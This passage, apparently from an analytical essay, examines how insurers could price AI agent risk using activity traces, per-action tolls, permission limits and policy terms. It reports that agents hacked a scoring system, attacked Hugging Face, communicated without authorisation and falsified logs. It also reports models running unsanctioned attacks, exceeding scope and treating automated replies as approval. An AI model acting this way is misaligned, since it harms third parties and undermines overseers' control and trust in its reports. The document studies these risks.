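The same method can score the refund agent. Suppose the agent handles each refund in four steps. It reads the request, looks up the order, checks the policy and pays. Only the payment has a score above zero. If the weighted sum of its other four scores were 0.7 (an invented figure), the default curve would give an ordinary refund a 28% chance of failure. But the agent's chance of causing a claim, also an invented figure, is one in 10 million per refund.

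Xu and colleagues expect insurers to adjust the curve's two numbers to fit. But to choose numbers that give one in 10 million, an insurer would already need to know how often refunds lead to claims, and it lacks that information.

The scores also can't identify the refund agent's typical mistake, because the method measures an action's potential harm better than its correctness. A wrong $250 refund and a correct one involve the same type of action, the same amount and the same clear record in the log. Only the uncertainty score might differ, and measuring it properly requires running the agent several times on the same request. The 400 mistaken payments would therefore look much like 400 correct ones.

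Xu and colleagues tested how well their risk signal predicts failure on 5,000 traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs. Given a failed task and a successful one, the signal rated the failed task as riskier 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls scored 67.6%, and the trace score alone scored 54.8%. Passing a score through an S-shaped curve cannot change how it ranks traces, so the risk signal must use information beyond the trace score.

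The relationship can even reverse. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, agents that did very little sometimes failed because company policy had stopped them from acting. In coding, failures more often came with risky actions. The refund agent works in customer service, but most of the evidence comes from a different kind of bounded agent.

### The pricing results

The main experiment used 25,000 synthetic episodes, in five batches of 5,000, covering four types of customer and four types of task. One pricing method used only the customer's choice of AI product and set the same price for everyone, missing the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode. Trace pricing, which also used the customer, the task and the trace, missed by $569.

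Most of the flat price's unfairness comes from ignoring the task. The flat price overcharged lower-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharged financial customers by up to $55,000. Under the paper's cost assumptions, the average claim cost per episode is $75,200 for financial work, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support tasks, $300 for documents, and $19,900 overall. The overcharges and undercharges match the differences between each task's average and the overall average, so an insurer could remove them by asking what kind of work the agent does, without reading activity logs.

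A fairer test of the logs compares trace pricing with a price based on customer and task. Xu and colleagues find that this price does better than the flat one but worse than trace pricing. So in the simulation, traces account for only part of the fall from $17,700 to $569.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 real coding traces from SWE-smith. To check that it hadn't just memorised what each type of customer costs, they left out one type at a time, fitted the prices to the others, and tested them on the omitted type.

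| Customer type left out | Traces | Average error, flat price | Average error, trace price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 709 | $4,067 | $271 |
| Read-only | 162 | $2,558 | $10 |
| Support | 88 | $2,322 | $154 |
| Financial | 41 | $6,080 | $1,890 |

Trace pricing did worst on financial customers, who had the fewest traces and the most extreme losses. Accurate pricing also matters most for these customers.

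Better prices did not reduce losses, since a premium only moves a loss from the customer to the insurer. Human review did reduce them in a test on the real traces. The method sent an episode for review when the expected saving exceeded the cost. This led to review of 18.8% of episodes and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A rule that stopped every deletion, database action or payment intervened in 25.7% of episodes and reduced that average to about $5,000.

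### Losses calculated by rule

Neither experiment involved paid claims. In the synthetic one, the program draws a true probability of failure for each episode and adds random noise to it to generate the trace's scores. It then sets the "loss" equal to the true probability multiplied by the average cost for the task. The scores are therefore close to the probability used to calculate the loss, so a method that reads traces is bound to do well.

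The 1,000 coding traces record real agent actions, but the customers' assets and dollar losses come from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote. Those rules calculate losses from the trace's risk and the customer's exposure, which trace pricing also uses. The average error of $10 for read-only customers shows that the price closely matches the rules' output, but not how close it would be to a paid claim. The 72% reduction from human review has the same weakness, because the rules also set how much loss each review prevents.

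An audit of 300 labels addresses part of this concern. It covered all 117 traces rated high-risk under the rules, all 12 rated low-risk, and 171 in between. An expert reviewed suggested labels and left 295 unchanged. The reviewed risk category matched the category assigned under the rules in 92.7% of cases. The reasoning behind the loss was rated fully convincing in 53.7% of cases and at least partly convincing in the rest.

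This is reasonable evidence that the rules aren't absurd. But people who see a suggested answer first are more likely to accept it, and an expert can agree that a database deletion is dangerous without knowing whether it would cost $5,000 or $500,000. Xu and colleagues accept that the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses. They also tried to map 10,037 public cyber incidents to their loss categories, and all but one fit. That supports the list of categories but doesn't show how often agents cause each kind of loss.

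### Theorem 1

The argument that only defined roles are insurable rests partly on a theorem about data. It compares flat pricing, which uses only the product's identity, with trace pricing, which fits a linear formula to features of the customer, task and trace. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_flat − E_trace ≥ Δ − C × B² × R² × √((d × log n + log(1/δ)) / n)

The left side measures the improvement in accuracy as the reduction in average squared error. On the right, Δ is the improvement the insurer would get with unlimited data, and the other term is a penalty for having only n episodes. B is the largest possible loss, R is the largest size of any episode's feature list, d is the number of features, and C is a constant.

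The invented pair illustrates Δ. Suppose both agents run on the same model. The flat price of $5,500 from section 1 would be wrong by $4,500 for every customer. Telling the agents apart would remove an average squared error of 4,500², or 20.25 million. The insurer could do this from the deployer's description of the agent, so Δ includes some information that doesn't come from traces.

Trace pricing has a guaranteed advantage once Δ exceeds the penalty. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that happens when n reaches about

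B⁴ × R⁴ × d / Δ²

A defined role limits d, the number of features. If each step has F distinct features and there are at most T steps, d is at most F × T. For example, a role that allows 8 types of action over at most 50 steps would have up to 400 features, while an open-ended agent with 500 tools and traces of up to 5,000 steps could have 2.5 million. All else equal, the stated data requirement would be 6,250 times as large for the open-ended agent. The true multiple could be higher, because longer traces would also increase R unless the insurer rescaled the features.

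### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives a minimum for the improvement, so it identifies an amount of data that is enough but doesn't prove that less would fail. With too few episodes, the minimum is negative and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, though the real improvement could still be large. To prove that nobody can price open-ended agents from traces, Xu and colleagues would need an upper limit on what any method could achieve with the available data.

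Even if trace pricing failed, the insurer could still offer coverage at the flat price that the theorem uses for comparison. That price might be a poor one, and adverse selection might drive some customers away.

The 2.5 million features are also only an upper limit. The paper's method reduces a trace of any length to a single risk score, then adds facts about the customer and task, rather than using a separate feature for every tool at every step. An insurer could reduce the business agent's trace in the same way, since its emails, payments and code changes all have a type, a blast radius and a degree of irreversibility. The reduction would lose information, as it does for the refund agent, but the number of tools would no longer determine how much data the insurer needed.

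The size of the largest loss can affect the data requirement more than the number of features does. If the largest possible loss, B, grew tenfold while Δ stayed the same, the requirement would grow 10,000-fold, more than the extra tools and steps add in the example. If every loss grew fivefold, the requirement would stay the same, because B⁴ and Δ² would both grow 625-fold. An insurer can cap B with a policy limit, because B includes only what the insurer might have to pay.

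The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent and come from a stable source. Both assumptions fail for real agents, because one fault can affect many customers and developers keep replacing the models. This weakens the guarantee for bounded agents, and probably weakens it more for open-ended ones, because their later choices depend on what they did earlier and on what a new model makes possible.

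### Could a claims adjuster check the price?

Xu and colleagues concede that software can compress a general-purpose agent's traces into a manageable number of features. They argue instead that insurance contracts need the agent to have a defined role, because without one an adjuster could not verify why the insurer had put a trace in one risk group rather than another, and a customer could not know which activities the premium covered.

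The concern about verification is persuasive when a neural network does the compression, because its features may mean nothing to the people disputing a claim. It is much less persuasive for the paper's own five scores, because an adjuster could check that an agent permanently deleted a file and that the rules score permanent deletion as 1, whatever the agent's wider goal was.

An insurer can also define what a policy covers without listing every task the agent may perform. General liability insurance applies to most of what a company does, and it defines its cover by type of loss. A policy for the business agent could likewise cover deleted data, payments to the wrong account and defamatory emails, each up to a limit.

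A broad goal does create a problem that listing types of loss can't fully solve, because the insurer has to distinguish a mistake from a business decision that turned out badly. The retailer's refund policy makes it fairly easy to decide whether the refund agent should have paid. But if the business agent signs a long warehouse lease and sales then fall, it may not have broken any rule. An insurer that covered such losses would be guaranteeing the retailer's profits, but excluding them might leave many of the most expensive things the agent could do uninsured. Xu and colleagues don't make this argument, but it supports their conclusion better than the theorem does.

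Pricing from activity logs is also difficult because a log exists only after the agent has acted, while a company usually wants to know its premium in advance. As with tests, last month's log is a fair guide to the refund agent's future work but a poor guide to the business agent's, because that agent may move from advertising to supplier contracts.

Xu and colleagues describe a premium that changes as the agent works, so the insurer would not need to forecast. It starts at a level set for the type of task, then moves with the estimated chance of failure. In their database example, that chance rises from 4.7% to 22%, so the premium would end at nearly five times its starting level. Companies buy insurance partly to exchange an uncertain cost for a known one, and a changing premium would remove some of that benefit.

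The paper recommends its method for work such as translation, compliance review, coding and audits, and rules it out for open-ended exploration, agents that improve themselves, and agents that create new goals during deployment. For those, it suggests waiting for narrower roles, explicit caps or public governance. However, an explicit cap can make an open-ended agent insurable without narrowing its goal.

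### Pricing one action at a time

If an insurer can't price a broad goal as a whole, it might price each step the agent takes towards it. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and prices every action with outside effects. The price, which Chen calls a toll, depends on how much more risk the action carries than a safe alternative fixed in the contract, such as drafting a payment for approval instead of making it.

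The deployer starts with a reserve, which is capital set aside for possible losses. When the agent proposes an action, the software makes a cautious estimate of the extra loss. If the remaining reserve covers the estimate, the software deducts that amount and gives the agent a single-use permission. If the situation changes before the agent acts, the permission lapses and the software has to make a new estimate. If the reserve is too small, the agent gets the safe alternative.

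| Type of action | Example | What happens if the budget is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | View an order | Goes ahead, with no toll |
| Adding a record | Save an internal note | Goes ahead, with no toll |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon within the cap | Goes ahead, with no toll |
| Changing a record | Update an address | The software shows the change without making it |
| Destroying data | Delete an account | The software logs the proposal |
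| Large payment | Pay a refund above the cap | The software drafts it for approval |
| Outside commitment | Email a customer | The software refers it to a person |

Under this system, the business agent would use up its budget faster because it sends emails and makes large payments. The insurer would not have to define "open-ended" or decide how broad the agent's goal was.

Chen tested the system in four settings: a simulated refund service, a database, and published records of agents handling retail and airline customers. The budget needed to release half of the agent's authority ranged from 289 units for refunds to 6,457 for the database, and was higher in settings where the worst actions are harder to undo. But Chen chose the loss values, and all four settings involve fairly specific tasks. The comparison therefore supports charging for dangerous permissions but doesn't test whether a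 broad goal adds risk.

In the refund simulation, which has only five scenarios, a fixed limit on each action released about 75% of the agent's authority and left an average loss of $287. A budget of 700 units released 77% and left an average loss of $147. The simulation counted wrongly refused refunds as losses, so a system that blocked everything would still have shown losses.

A live trial suggests that losses depend on the model as well as its permissions. Three models worked on a database containing a table that looked unused but wasn't. With a budget of 500 units, the system blocked every harmful action. With 6,500 units, enough to permit deletion, both OpenAI models deleted the table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five, so its average loss was $540, compared with $1,350 for each OpenAI model. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models, but an insurer that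 looked only at permissions would have charged the same premium for all three.

### Can separately priced steps cover a broad goal?

An agent might avoid tolls by splitting one large action into many small ones. Chen found this weakness in an early version of the system. A single $500 refund needed 675 units of reserve, so a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons each fell within the cap for small payments, so the agent could give away the same $500 without using any reserve.

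The revised version adds up payments to the same customer over a period. For a total of E dollars, the reserve is 1.5 × (E − 50) units, or zero if the total is below $50, so ten coupons together need 675 units, the same as one refund. The software also calculates the reserve for all the coupons before it allows any of them.

That solution still wouldn't prevent the refund agent's hypothetical $100,000 loss if the 400 mistaken refunds went to 400 different customers. Each $250 refund would need 300 units, so all 400 would go through if every customer had a separate budget of 500, as in the test. The insurer could instead set one budget for the whole retailer, but a budget of 500 would block the second refund of the day, even if it was correct. The shared budget would have to be larger, based on how much the retailer normally refunds.

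The boundary within which the software adds up actions therefore matters. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves that splitting an action can't reduce the total toll inside one boundary. Each toll is the increase in a total charge that depends on cumulative exposure, so the intermediate steps cancel out and the sum depends only on the starting and final exposure. The result doesn't apply across boundaries. A deployer could try to start again with a new session, a related company or another agent, so the contract would have to treat these as one customer. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends the same approach to deployers who choose what to deploy and report in order to pay less, and cautions that a contract that resists such manipulation can still allow safety failures.

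The proof also assumes that, within a boundary, past actions affect the expected loss only through cumulative exposure and outside conditions. This is fairly realistic for refunds, where two $250 mistakes cost about $500 in either order, but much less realistic for a broad goal. Suppose the business agent cuts a price on the retailer's website, emails customers about the offer, and then restores the old price before most of them can buy. Each price change is easy to reverse, and the email was accurate when sent, but the three steps together could lead to a claim for misleading advertising.

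The toll on the email could include this risk, because Chen calculates tolls from the losses expected by the end of the task. But the calculation depends on an assumption about what the agent will do after each action. The refund agent will almost certainly take the next request from the queue. To price the business agent's email correctly, the insurer would need to predict that the agent would restore the old price. An insurer that prices each step separately therefore still has to predict what an open-ended agent will do.

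Long tasks also make the reserves harder to estimate. Suppose an insurer wants at most a 5% chance that any action in a task costs more than its reserve, and divides this allowance equally between the actions, as Chen does. Each action can then have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its reserve in a 50-step task, and at most a 1 in 100,000 chance in a 5,000-step task. Conformal prediction, the statistical method Chen uses to set a safety margin from past errors, would need about 1,000 comparable past actions for the short task and 100,000 for the long one. A refund agent that handles 100,000 requests a year could supply that many, but the business agent might never send 100,000 comparable emails to suppliers.

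The reserves aren't premiums either, and an insurer would still need to know the expected loss to set a fair premium. In the database test, the reserve needed to release every action averaged 9,602 units per task, while the average loss without any controls was about $1,075. In the refund simulation, the figures were 520 units and $302. An insurer that charged the full reserve would collect about nine times the average loss from database customers but less than twice the average loss from refund customers.

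Pricing by action is more convincing as a way to limit coverage. An insurer could offer the business agent a small budget and pay only for losses from actions that the software had approved. The agent could still work towards higher profit, but a person would have to approve most of its emails and large payments. A deployer that wanted fewer interruptions would have to buy a larger budget, which would give it a financial reason to narrow the agent's permissions, though not necessarily its goal.

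## Do limited permissions mean limited risk when goals cannot be seen?

The refund agent could cause a loss much larger than a run of mistaken refunds if it got past its limits. Its single queue, payment cap and clear end point make it look cheap to insure, but they only describe what the retailer wants the agent to do and what its software should allow. Nobody can read the model's objective to rule out a breach, so the discount depends on how often agents break their limits and how much it costs when they do.

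### What an underwriter can inspect

Before offering a price, an underwriter can check an agent's permissions, instructions, logs and past behaviour. For permissions, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions a "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three powers: to process input from untrusted sources, to access private data, and to communicate with outsiders or make important internal changes. An attacker who hides instructions in a message then can't use the agent both to reach private data and to send it out or alter it.

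The refund agent breaks this rule because it reads messages from strangers, looks up customers' orders and makes payments. The business agent breaks it too, so the rule gives an insurer no reason to price the two differently.

Instructions are easy to read but may not restrain the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested agents' hacking skills on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but the agents also had live internet access. Agents went beyond the intended boundary in 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. An underwriter should therefore give much more credit for blocking an agent's connections than for telling it in a prompt to stay within limits.

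Logs and past behaviour are more informative about ordinary work than about unusual situations. If the refund agent has handled 50,000 requests without touching anything outside the payment system, it will probably handle the next ordinary request the same way. The underwriter learns less from that record about how the agent would respond to a request it can't resolve within its cap.

### The Hugging Face incident

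In July 2026, OpenAI gave many agents cybersecurity problems to solve, intending each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the research nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This happened even though agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

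The agents may not have needed an objective of their own to go this far. Many had received problems that were impossible to solve because of a flaw in the test. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass anyway. The refund agent could face similar pressure if it was told to empty the queue and one customer was owed more than the cap. It might close the request without paying, or look for another way to pay. An insurer therefore has to allow for acts outside the task even if it is confident that the model has no hidden goal.

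The incident also shows why a list of permissions can mislead. The agents communicated using access they had for routine work. An underwriter reading the list would probably have considered that access harmless.

Logs were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. An insurer that relies on logs to set prices or settle claims should ask for copies that the agent can't alter.

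The incident is good evidence that agents can leave a limited task, but it doesn't show how often a commercial agent would. A retailer's refund agent is very different from the OpenAI agents, which were working on hacking problems and included an unusually persistent internal model. The number of attackers also can't be turned into a failure rate, because the agents influenced one another. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

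### Can anyone read the objective?

Investigators study why a model did something mainly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, or by analysing its internal calculations. The METR investigation relied mostly on chains of thought. It had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, far more than an insurer would normally see, but its conclusions about their motives were still tentative.

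The work took six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that their main tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

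Investigating a dispute over one refund agent would cost much less than investigating an attack by hundreds of agents. But the refund agent's premium in section 1 was only $2,300 a year, so an insurer couldn't afford a small fraction of this work for each customer.

A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behavior. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, OpenAI stresses that it is important to develop ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

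Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, such as which artificial neurons become active before it chooses an action. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses it as a possible tool for investigating insurance claims, but considers it unlikely to be practical in the near term. Researchers disagree about how reliable and mature the tools are. The tools also require extensive access to the model, which developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse.

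Underwriting would demand even more of these tools than claims work does. An underwriter would need to know that the model has no unwanted objective in any situation it might encounter over the next year, whereas a claims investigator wants to know why an agent took one past action. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. If a model version stays in use for only three months, it could be replaced before the investigation ends.

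### How much of the discount survives

An insurer can still calculate how much the unseen risk matters. Let e be the yearly probability that the refund agent causes a $500,000 loss outside its limits, for whatever reason. Using the invented figures for the pair, its expected loss becomes

$1,000 + e × $500,000

| Yearly probability e (invented) | Refund agent's expected loss | Discount from the business agent's $10,000 |
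|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 90% |
| 0.1% | $1,500 | 85% |
| 1% | $6,000 | 40% |
| 1.8% | $10,000 | None |

At 0.1%, the discount hardly changes. At 1%, the refund agent is still cheaper to insure, but five-sixths of its expected loss comes from acts outside its limits. At 1.8%, the discount disappears. The refund agent would then cause claims more often than the business agent (2.8% a year compared with 2%), though its average claim would be smaller.

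The break-even point depends on how much damage the agent could do. If an out-of-scope loss cost $5 million, the discount would disappear at a yearly probability of 0.18%. If it cost $100,000, the probability would have to reach 9%.

The calculation also assumes that the business agent's $10,000 already includes everything it might do against the retailer's wishes. If both agents instead run on the same model, and its tendency to misbehave adds the same amount to each, the expected losses at 1.8% would be $10,000 for the refund agent and $19,000 for the business agent. That would still justify a discount of about 47% for the refund agent. The true figure is probably between these two cases. The business agent has few limits to break, so its 2% claim frequency should already include much of what would count as out of scope for the refund agent. But a model that ignores limits could also do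 more damage with wider access.

Hidden goals are therefore a good reason to reduce the discount, but not to eliminate it unless the refund agent's limits do very little to contain the agent.

### Why test rates are not claim rates

An insurer has far too few claims to estimate a yearly probability as small as e. It also can't use the attack rates from AISI's September 2026 safety tests as its estimate of e. In those simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

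AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that researchers switched off safeguards that would normally block such attacks so they could measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. That is a sensible way to study a model, but a commercial customer would normally have the safeguards on. The simulations also gave the model a cybersecurity evaluation to complete, and an attack is much more likely in that setting than when an agent is handling refund requests.

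The units don't match either, because the test rate is per run and e is a probability per policy-year. Applying the 29.2% test rate to the refund agent's 100,000 requests a year would give 29,200 attacks, which is absurd. A successful attack becomes a claim only if it causes a loss, somebody discovers the loss, and the policy covers it. AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

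Other tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls in realistic browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites another OpenAI test, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket sells security products and OpenAI sells the models, so both have commercial interests. Still, all the results could be correct, because the tests measured behaviour in different situations. An insurer comparing the models for refund work would learn more from OpenAI's office tests than from AISI's simulations, but it would want an independent tester to repeat the office tests.

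### Shared ignorance and private facts

Not knowing e is less of a problem for an insurer if its customers don't know it either. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all refund agents have an e of 0.1% and half 1%, and nobody can tell which is which. Their average expected loss is $3,750. An insurer could charge this amount plus a loading for the chance that its estimate of the average is wrong. Cover would be more expensive than if everyone had better information, but no deployer would know that it had one of the safer agents and was overpaying.

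If each deployer learns its own agent's type during a trial but the insurer doesn't, the $3,750 price leads to adverse selection, because it is $2,250 too high for the safer group and $2,250 too low for the riskier one. A larger loading would make this worse, because even more of the safer group would leave.

A developer may have seen a model break its limits in internal tests, but the deployer usually buys the insurance. If neither the deployer nor the insurer knows about those tests, the deployer can't use them to decide whether to buy. Adverse selection begins if the developer warns some of its customers, arranges cover for them, or buys insurance for itself, because it would then have the strongest reason to insure the models it trusts least.

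Such facts can make a large difference. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes researchers' attempts to extract copyrighted texts from several developers' models. The results varied widely even though the models were similar in capability and age, apparently because their safeguards differed. An insurer that judged the models by capability would have treated them as similar risks.

Better research is the main remedy for what neither the insurer nor the deployer knows, but the deployer should disclose what only it knows. An insurer could ask whether an agent has ever acted outside its limits, and reserve the right to refuse a claim if the answer was false. But a deployer that never reads its logs could truthfully answer that it knows of no such case, so the insurer would also have to ask who reviews the logs and how often.

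### Pricing a limit without knowing the goal

Insurers already cover risks from people whose intentions they can't see. Many companies, for example, buy insurance against theft by their employees. Underwriters ask whether the same person can approve and record a payment, which payments need a second signature, and how often somebody outside the team checks the accounts. These controls limit what any employee can take, so underwriters don't have to predict which employee will steal.

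A payment cap can do the same for an agent. Suppose the retailer gives the refund agent a separate account that never holds more than $100,000, and the agent can cause a loss only by spending this money. An out-of-scope loss would then be at most $100,000 instead of $500,000. If e is 1%, the agent's expected loss would fall from $6,000 to $2,000, even though nobody had learned anything about its goals.

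This convincingly answers the claim that insurers must understand an agent's objective before they can price its risk, but only for losses that the limit caps. An empty account doesn't stop the agent from revealing a customer's address or making a false promise in a message. For those risks, the retailer would need other controls, such as access to only one order at a time or a fixed set of replies.

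The comparison with employees also has weaknesses. An employee who steals may lose a job or go to prison, but an agent has no salary or liberty to lose. Some employee-theft policies pay only if the employee meant to cause the loss, so applying them to agents would make every claim depend on the model's goals. Trout and colleagues ask whether an agent's deceptive acts against its developer's wishes would trigger existing exclusions, and conclude that traditional policies do not adequately address the question.

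In the US, policies that cover employee theft commonly stop covering an employee once the employer learns that the person has stolen before. AI insurers could usefully copy this by suspending cover for out-of-scope losses when a deployer learns that its agent has got past a limit, and restoring it when the deployer has fixed the gap.

### Writing a scope condition

Marine insurance is another useful model. A ship's policy may set navigation limits, for example by excluding icy waters in winter. An owner who wants to sail beyond them can tell the insurer and pay an extra premium. The insurer has to know where the ship goes, but not why. An agent's equivalent of navigation limits is a list of permitted tools, accounts and types of transaction.

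An agent that crosses the line without the deployer's permission differs from a captain who crosses it with the owner's. A scope condition that excluded both would remove cover when the agent's controls failed, and cover for that failure may be the main reason the deployer bought insurance. The deployer can control its settings but not what the model tries to do, so a better condition would require the deployer to keep the payment cap and access restrictions in force, and would still cover the loss if the agent got past them.

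The insurer would also need to define an out-of-scope act. In October 2026, three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary guidance on agent incidents that could be a starting point. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines an incident as a significant "uninstructed" action that compromises the operator's controls on the scope of a task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A claims adjuster could apply most of this definition without deciding what the model was trying to achieve.

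The part about attackers would be harder to apply. Somebody might hide instructions in a web page, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that such a page may change or disappear before an investigator sees it. If the insurance covered uninstructed acts but excluded attacks, the insurer and the deployer could end up arguing about a page that no longer existed. The insurer could avoid this dispute by covering both on the same terms. The guidance also counts breaches of "implicit" policies, a term too vague for an insurance contract, so an insurer would probably want the limits in writing.

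A policy that covers only approved actions should also state that approval must come from a named person with authority to refuse. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

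### Who keeps the loss

Insurers can also reduce what they pay by changing the policy. With a deductible, the policyholder pays the first part of each claim. A sublimit caps the insurer's payment for one type of loss, and an exclusion removes coverage for it. The table compares these terms for the refund agent at an e of 1%. For simplicity, every ordinary claim costs $100,000 and every out-of-scope claim costs $500,000 unless an enforced cap stops it.

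| Terms (all figures invented) | Insurer's expected payout | Expected loss left with deployer or victim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| $25,000 deductible per claim | $5,500 | $500 | $6,000 |
| $100,000 sublimit on out-of-scope losses | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Exclusion of out-of-scope losses | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Full cover, with an enforced $100,000 cap on every loss | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

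Only the enforced cap reduces total expected losses in this example. The insurer's expected payout is the same with the sublimit as with the cap, so the premium could be the same too, but with the sublimit someone else bears $4,000 a year of expected losses.

Exclusions can therefore make a task-bounded agent look safer than it is. With out-of-scope losses excluded, the refund agent's expected payout would be $1,000, compared with $10,000 for the business agent. But if the business agent had full cover, the exclusion would account for more than half of the $9,000 difference.

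If the retailer bears the excluded loss, it has a reason to improve its controls. But if the agent damages another company and the retailer can't afford to pay, the victim bears the loss, although it had no say in the agent's permissions. The retailer then has less reason to improve its controls, because it can't lose more than it owns. Sublimits create the same problem for losses above the amount the insurer pays.

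The effect of a deductible depends on what counts as one claim. If the refund agent made 400 mistaken payments of $250 and the policy treated them as a single claim, the insurer would pay $75,000 after the $25,000 deductible. If the policy treated each payment as a separate claim, the insurer would pay nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. It suggests that AI policies specify the factor that connects related losses, such as a shared faulty dataset.

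### Permissions that widen after purchase

Deployers often have good reasons to give an agent more freedom. The retailer might raise the refund cap before Christmas, let the agent email customers in spring, and connect it to suppliers' accounts in summer. Each change saves staff time, and none turns the refund agent into the business agent. But if the agent's annualized expected loss were $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $7,000 in successive quarters (invented figures), the insurer would have based its premium on $1,000 when the average over the policy was $3,500.

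Moral hazard makes this more likely. Suppose the last change saved the retailer $2,000 a year but added $3,000 to its expected loss. An uninsured retailer would have reason to refuse it. With full cover and a fixed premium, the retailer would keep the saving while the insurer paid for the additional losses. A $25,000 deductible might not change the decision, because the insurer would still pay most of a large claim.

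Zhu's clause on reporting material changes addresses this, but a deployer may honestly think no single step is material. An insurer could instead list the changes that require notice, such as any new tool, any higher cap or the removal of any approval step. It could also agree on the additional premium for common changes in advance, so the retailer would know what supplier access would cost before granting it. In the example, an additional premium of $3,000 would make the change unprofitable.

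Insurers could also monitor changes in use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that model providers supply anonymised summaries of what a customer's agents produce. If these showed the share of ordinary customer support falling and that of financial advice rising, the insurer could ask why. The summaries might not reveal a higher refund cap, because the agent's messages would look much the same.

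The penalty for an unreported change should be proportionate. Under the UK's Marine Insurance Act 1906, once a policyholder broke a warranty (a strict promise in the policy), the insurer did not have to cover later losses, even if the policyholder fixed the breach. The Insurance Act 2015 instead suspends cover until the policyholder remedies the breach, if a remedy is possible. The newer rule suits agents better. If the retailer raised the cap for one weekend and then restored it, it would lose cover only for that weekend's losses.

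An agent's effective reach can also grow when its deployer changes only the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The network had strong controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

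Still, a limit that contained last year's model may not contain a newer one. The US agencies' guidance recommends designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. For an insurer, this means retesting the refund agent's limits after a model upgrade.

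## What do correlated losses do to the price difference?

When a developer releases a new version of a model, thousands of deployers may start using it within days. If that version has a defect, or can get past controls that contained the previous version, one insurer could receive thousands of claims with the same cause. This accumulation risk raises premiums because the insurer must hold capital for an unusually bad year in addition to covering average losses. The price difference between the two invented agents could widen if the refund agent's limits still work during the shared failure, or almost disappear if they don't.

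### Why a larger pool doesn't help

With one refund-agent policy, the insurer pays either nothing or $100,000 in a year, with a standard deviation of about $9,950. If claims are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is this figure divided by the square root of the number of policies. With 10,000 policies it is about $100, so the insurer can be fairly sure of paying close to the expected $1,000 per policy. For business agents, the same number of policies reduces the standard deviation from $70,000 to $700. If the insurer added half the reduced standard deviation to the expected loss as a loading, the premiums would be about $1,050 for a refund agent and $10,350 for a business agent, and their ratio would stay close to ten.

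Xu and colleagues model what happens when policyholders share a cause of loss. Each year, a common shock hits every policy with probability q. Losses average μ₀ per policy in an ordinary year and μ₁ in a shock year. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

q(1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

The number of policies does not appear in this formula. Pooling averages out the differences between policies, but it does not affect whether the year is ordinary or a shock year.

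If an insurer has a very large portfolio and its assets per policy fall short of the average shock-year loss by some fixed amount, its chance of running out of money is at least q. Selling more policies on the same terms doesn't reduce that chance.

### The invented pair with a shared defect

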